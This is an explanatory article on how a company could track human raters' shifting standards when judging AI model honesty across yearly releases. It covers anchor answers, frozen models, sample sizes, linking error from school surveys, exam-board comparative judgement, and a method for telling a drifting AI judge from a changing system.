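None of the public panels has judged the same answers for several years, but a company that releases a model every year could set up a panel that does. To track honesty, for example, it could recruit 252 raters in four groups of 63 and have each rater judge two answers to each of 60 prompts in every round.

For 45 of the prompts, one answer comes from the new release and the other from a frozen model. The other 15 prompts come from the company's bank of 100, each stored with two answers that raters judged in an earlier round. The answers in the bank range from terrible to excellent. The software shuffles old and new prompts together and hides dates and model names. For each prompt, the rater picks the more honest answer, scores both answers from 0 to 10, and marks each as acceptable or not.

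### Why the old answers are unmarked and shuffled

The company doesn't mark which answers are old, because raters who knew might try to repeat their earlier scores. It shuffles the answers because people's standards can shift as they work. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) observed this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, for which two of them marked uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. One found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set, and reported becoming more sensitive to some uses. The other's share fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. Each set mixed papers from different years in random order, so a change in either person's mood affected all the years about equally, which made comparisons between years more reliable than the percentages themselves.

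The share of stored pairs should stay at a quarter in every round, since the mix of good and bad answers affects how strictly people judge. Storing the answers in pairs also helps, because an average answer can look poor beside an excellent one, and its score might change if it were paired with a different answer each year.

On Chatbot Arena, a voter who rejects both answers doesn't record which was better, so the site collects fewer preferences as voters become stricter. Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters in every comparison to choose the better answer and separately judge whether the answers are acceptable. A rater who finds both answers dishonest still has to pick the less dishonest one, and the company can track preferences and standards separately.

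After each round, the longest-serving group leaves and 63 new people join. Three quarters of the new panel have therefore judged the previous release too, and nobody stays for more than four rounds, which limits the effects of practice. The company pays the group that leaves to judge its stored pairs once more in the next round, so that it can tell whether the recruits are stricter or the whole panel has become stricter.

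### What stored answers and frozen models detect

Chen and colleagues call fixed answers the stricter anchor because stored pairs, unlike a frozen model, keep the task the same. Using both lets the company distinguish between causes that would look identical in the new release's scores.

| What has changed | Stored answers | Frozen model | New release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are stricter | Scores fall | Scores fall | Scores fall |
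| Prompts are harder | No change | Scores fall | Scores fall |
| The new release is less honest | No change | No change | Scores fall |

If stored answers lose 0.4 points and the frozen model loses 0.7, stricter raters probably account for 0.4 and harder prompts for 0.3. The company shouldn't assume that harder prompts also lowered the new release's score by 0.3, because a better model may lose less on them.

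The frozen model is still useful because stored prompts can't include kinds of requests that people only began making later. It also gives every release the same opponent. The company should choose a model with open weights and run it itself with fixed settings, since an outside provider might change the settings or withdraw the model. After a few years, the opponent may be too weak. If one release beats it in 97% of comparisons and the next in 98%, the company learns little about which release is better. The company should then add a stronger frozen model and use both for at least one round.

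### How many raters the panel needs

The Duke study (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*) gives a rough starting figure. Its typical error for a single score implies that when one person rescores an unchanged text, the change in score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

The number of returning raters needed to detect an average shift of size d is

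n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of one person's change. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With σ = 2.22 and d = 0.3, the company needs about 430 returning raters who each judge one anchor twice. It would need four times as many to detect a shift half that size.

This number is uncertain. The Duke study had 63 participants, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 1.9 to 2.75, which would put the number between about 310 and 660. Its participants were also scientists who rated research ideas. A company should run a small pilot with its own raters and answers before choosing a panel size.

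Having each rater judge more anchors is usually cheaper than recruiting more people. With m anchors each, the required number becomes

n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

where ρ is the correlation between one rater's changes on different anchors. If the changes are independent, ρ is 0 and ten anchors do the work of ten raters. But a rater who has become stricter, or is just in a bad mood, will probably mark down several answers at once.

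| Anchors per rater | Raters needed if ρ = 0 | Raters needed if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 430 |
| 5 | 86 | 155 |
| 10 | 43 | 120 |
| 20 | 22 | 103 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the company would need at least 86 raters however many anchors each of them judged.

The choice of anchors adds another error. Suppose the panel's standard shifts by a different amount for each stored pair, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If all the raters judge the same ten pairs, the average shift for those pairs estimates the average for all possible pairs with a standard error of 0.5/√10, or 0.16 points. Detecting a shift of 0.3 points with 80% power requires a total standard error of no more than 0.107, so ten shared pairs would be too few, however many raters judged them.

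With 60 pairs, this error falls to 0.065. If each returning rater judges ten of the 60 and ρ is 0.2, the company needs about 190 returning raters. The panel therefore has 252 members, of whom 189 return each year. If a third of the members due to return dropped out, as in OpenAI's follow-up, the company would have to start with a panel of about 380. In these figures, each stored pair counts as one anchor, as if the second answer added no information.

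The acceptability verdicts are less precise because each one is a yes or a no. In the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, people changed about a quarter of their labels. If the panel's raters were equally inconsistent, 189 raters with ten pairs each could not detect a change smaller than 5 or 6 percentage points in the share of acceptable answers.

### Subtracting the shift from a new release's score

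To estimate how far the panel has moved, the company fits a simple model to the scores of the stored answers:

score = usual score of that answer + period effect + error

The period effect is how much higher or lower the whole panel scores the same answers than it did in the reference round. The company calculates it without the new release's answers, so that a change in the model can't affect the estimate of the change in the panel.

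Adding a term for each rater would make the period effect measure how individuals have changed, because the estimate would then depend mainly on people who judged in both rounds. That would help explain why the panel's scoring shifted. To correct scores, though, the company needs the estimate without rater terms, since newcomers also scored the new release.

Suppose last year's release averaged 7.0 and this year's averages 7.1, a rise of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.10. The stored answers lost 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.11. The corrected improvement is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, its standard error is

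√(0.10² + 0.11²) = 0.15

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. A company that reported 0.5 with the original standard error of 0.10 would be treating the correction as exact.

The errors may not be independent, because the same people judged the stored and the new answers. A rater who scored everything low this year lowered both averages, and the subtraction removes much of that error. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the standard error would be 0.11. The company can avoid guessing the correlation by repeating the whole calculation thousands of times with random samples of its raters and stored pairs. The spread of the results gives the standard error. Resampling only the raters would leave out the error that comes from the choice of pairs.

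As on Arena, events can also affect everyone's verdicts in the same week. If a values panel did all its work in the week after a chatbot scandal, the scandal alone might lower its scores. Subtracting the shift would still give a fair comparison of releases, because raters judged the stored answers in the same week. But the company couldn't conclude that people's standards had changed permanently. It could spread each round over two months and assign raters to weeks at random, which would at least show how much scores vary from week to week.

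### How stored answers go wrong

A rater who remembers giving an answer a 6 may give it another 6 to be consistent, which would hide drift. To check for this, the company gives each returning rater ten stored pairs that they have judged before and five that they haven't. If the familiar answers keep their scores while the unfamiliar ones score 0.4 points lower than other raters scored them last year, memory has probably hidden drift.

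Raters can also recognize old answers by their style. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that "rather than" was about seven times as frequent in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Their two annotators marked 8% to 12% of the 2026 uses as annoying, compared with at most 2% of the 2019 uses. The study covered research papers, but chatbots also have verbal habits that readers may tire of.

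Stored answers could mislead the company even if no rater guesses their age. Suppose raters come to see a fashionable phrase as a sign of insincerity. They mark down the new release, which uses the phrase constantly, but not the stored answers, which were written before it caught on. Scores on the stored answers stay the same, so the company concludes that its model has become less honest. Including recent answers in the bank would reveal the shift. The company can also ask departing raters to guess which answers were old, and check whether they do better than chance.

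Stored prompts may leak into training data, for instance if the company trains a model on its own evaluation records. This would not affect the old answers or their scores, but a release that had learned from the highest-rated answers would do unusually well on the same prompts. It would be a warning sign if a release beat the frozen model by much more on stored prompts than on new ones.

The bank should include answers from the whole range of scores, because scores near the end of the scale have little room to move further toward it. If every answer in the bank averaged 9.5 and raters became a full point more lenient, the average could rise by at most 0.5. Choosing answers by their scores can create false signs of drift, as it does in school tests, so the company borrows Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy. It has other raters score the chosen answers again before the round ends and uses those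 second scores as the baseline.

The panel's standard may shift by different amounts on different topics, or in opposite directions, as Measurement Incorporated reported for different traits of school essays. The company running the evaluation can estimate a separate shift for each topic and weight the shifts by how often each topic occurs in the new prompts. The estimates for individual topics are less precise because each uses fewer pairs. If the 60 pairs cover six topics equally, each topic has ten, and the smallest shift the panel can reliably detect in one topic is nearly 0.6 points, compared with 0.3 overall.

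### Linking error and the rotation of anchors

Replacing some stored pairs each year limits the damage from memory, dated style and leaks, but it leaves fewer shared pairs for comparing one round with the next. The international school surveys involve the same trade-off. Their organizers publish and replace some questions after each round, and plan to carry about 60% over to the next.

The uncertainty that comes from connecting two rounds in this way is called linking error. Martin, Mullis and colleagues (2012) describe two sources in *Estimating linking error in PIRLS*. The set of questions changes, and the shared questions may themselves become easier or harder relative to one another. They add linking error to the ordinary sampling errors of the two rounds:

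SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + SE_link²)

In Lithuania, the average reading score fell by 6.35 points between 2001 and 2006. The fall was statistically significant with a standard error of 3.1, but not after linking error was included, which raised the standard error to 3.3. None of the other 27 participants' results changed in this way, because the linking error averaged only 1.1 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 100.

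Martin and colleagues attribute the small error to the 49 questions that the two rounds shared. PISA, another international survey, had linking errors of 3.1 to 5.3 points in reading and science, with no more than 28 shared questions, but only 1.4 in mathematics, with 48. These figures don't show exactly how much each extra question reduces the error, because the surveys calculate it differently and mathematics may be easier to score consistently. PISA changed its formula in 2006 because questions about the same reading passage tend to shift together. Two answers to the same prompt may also shift together, which is another reason to count a stored pair as a single anchor.

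The values panel can copy the 60% rule by keeping 60 of its 100 stored pairs and replacing the other 40 with pairs from the latest round. It should choose which 40 to retire at random within each topic and score range, because retiring the pairs whose scores had changed most would discard the evidence of drift. It can publish the retired pairs so that outsiders can see what kind of answer the panel scored as a 4 or an 8.

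Errors build up when the company connects one round to the next over many years. If each link has a standard error of 0.107, a chain of four has one of about 0.21. The company can check the chain by keeping twenty of the original pairs in every round. This direct comparison may be no more precise, because it uses fewer answers and they have had longer to age. But if the chain shows a total shift of 0.2 and the twenty original pairs show 1.0, the company can't rely on either figure until it finds out why they differ.

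### Comparing old and new answers side by side

Exam boards have another way to connect two years, which doesn't require reproducing old scores. If this year's exam is harder than last year's, the mark needed for each grade should come down. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* explains that experts can compare pairs of pupils' scripts, one from each year, and decide which is better.

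In *Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales*, Benton presents an efficient version for scripts that already have marks. An analyst fits the judges' choices with an equation of the form

log-odds of preferring this year's script = a + b × (this year's mark − last year's mark)

The judges are equally likely to prefer either script when the difference in marks is −a/b. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, that difference is −4, so a script with 46 marks this year is as good as one with 50 last year. The board concludes that this year's paper was four marks harder and lowers a grade boundary from 50 to 46.

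The method has done well in tests against ordinary statistical equating. *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement* reports a close match in mathematics. In *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods against traditional statistical equating*, Curcin and Lee (2025), who work for England's exam regulator, report largely close agreement in several trials of different versions. The exam board OCR first used such comparisons to help set real grade boundaries in autumn 2020, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Exam board uses comparative judgement to help set GCSE grade boundaries*.

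Curcin and Lee also checked whether people tended to prefer work on easier papers. Raters of AI models might make a similar mistake by judging a plain answer to an easy question more honest than a careful answer to a hard one. The company can avoid this by giving the new release the same prompts as the old one. It can then show both releases' answers to today's raters to learn which release they now consider more honest.

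Comparing two releases doesn't tell a company whether either is honest enough. An exam board can carry its grade boundary over from one year to the next because last year's scripts already have one, and comparing them with this year's scripts only converts that boundary into this year's marks. A company could similarly work out which score today corresponds to last year's 7, but only the separate acceptability verdicts would show whether people still accept answers of that quality.

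### Was it the model or the judge?

Companies also use AI models to judge other models' answers, and a provider can update such a judge without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for telling whether a change in scores comes from the system being judged or from the judge. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. One calculation tracks the live system's scores, and another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the fixed set. The live system can't affect that gap, so if the gap changes, the judge must have changed.

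The check on the judge works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar. Each time the judge rescores an answer, the gambler bets part of their money on the gap having moved in a given direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 100 dollars is at most 1%. The company can therefore look at the result after every answer and still keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 1%. By contrast, repeating an ordinary significance test after every answer raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in Li's experiments in which nothing had changed.

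Li tested the method by replacing the judge, a version of Google's Gemini, with a newer, slightly more lenient version. With 200 fixed answers and a rescoring after every fifth live answer, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 fixed answers and a rescoring after every twentieth live answer, it did so in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

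A stricter judge is a harder test of the method because it also makes the live system look worse. If both alarms go off, the method attributes the change to the judge unless the judge's alarm comes much later than the system's. When Li instructed the judge to mark more strictly and allowed a delay of 300 answers, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 10 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in none on the second. Under this rule, if the system gets worse while the judge is changing, the company won't find out until it has recalibrated the judge.

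A human panel can replace the judge in this scheme, with the first panel's scores as the fixed labels. The method would then detect a shift in the panel, but it couldn't show whether the raters had become careless or more perceptive.

Li acknowledges that the labels may stop being a valid reference if the meaning of a criterion changes, and suggests relabelling the fixed answers from time to time. An AI judge that perfectly matches labels from 2024 is applying the 2024 standard, whether or not that standard is right. A company that relabels the answers should also keep the old labels.
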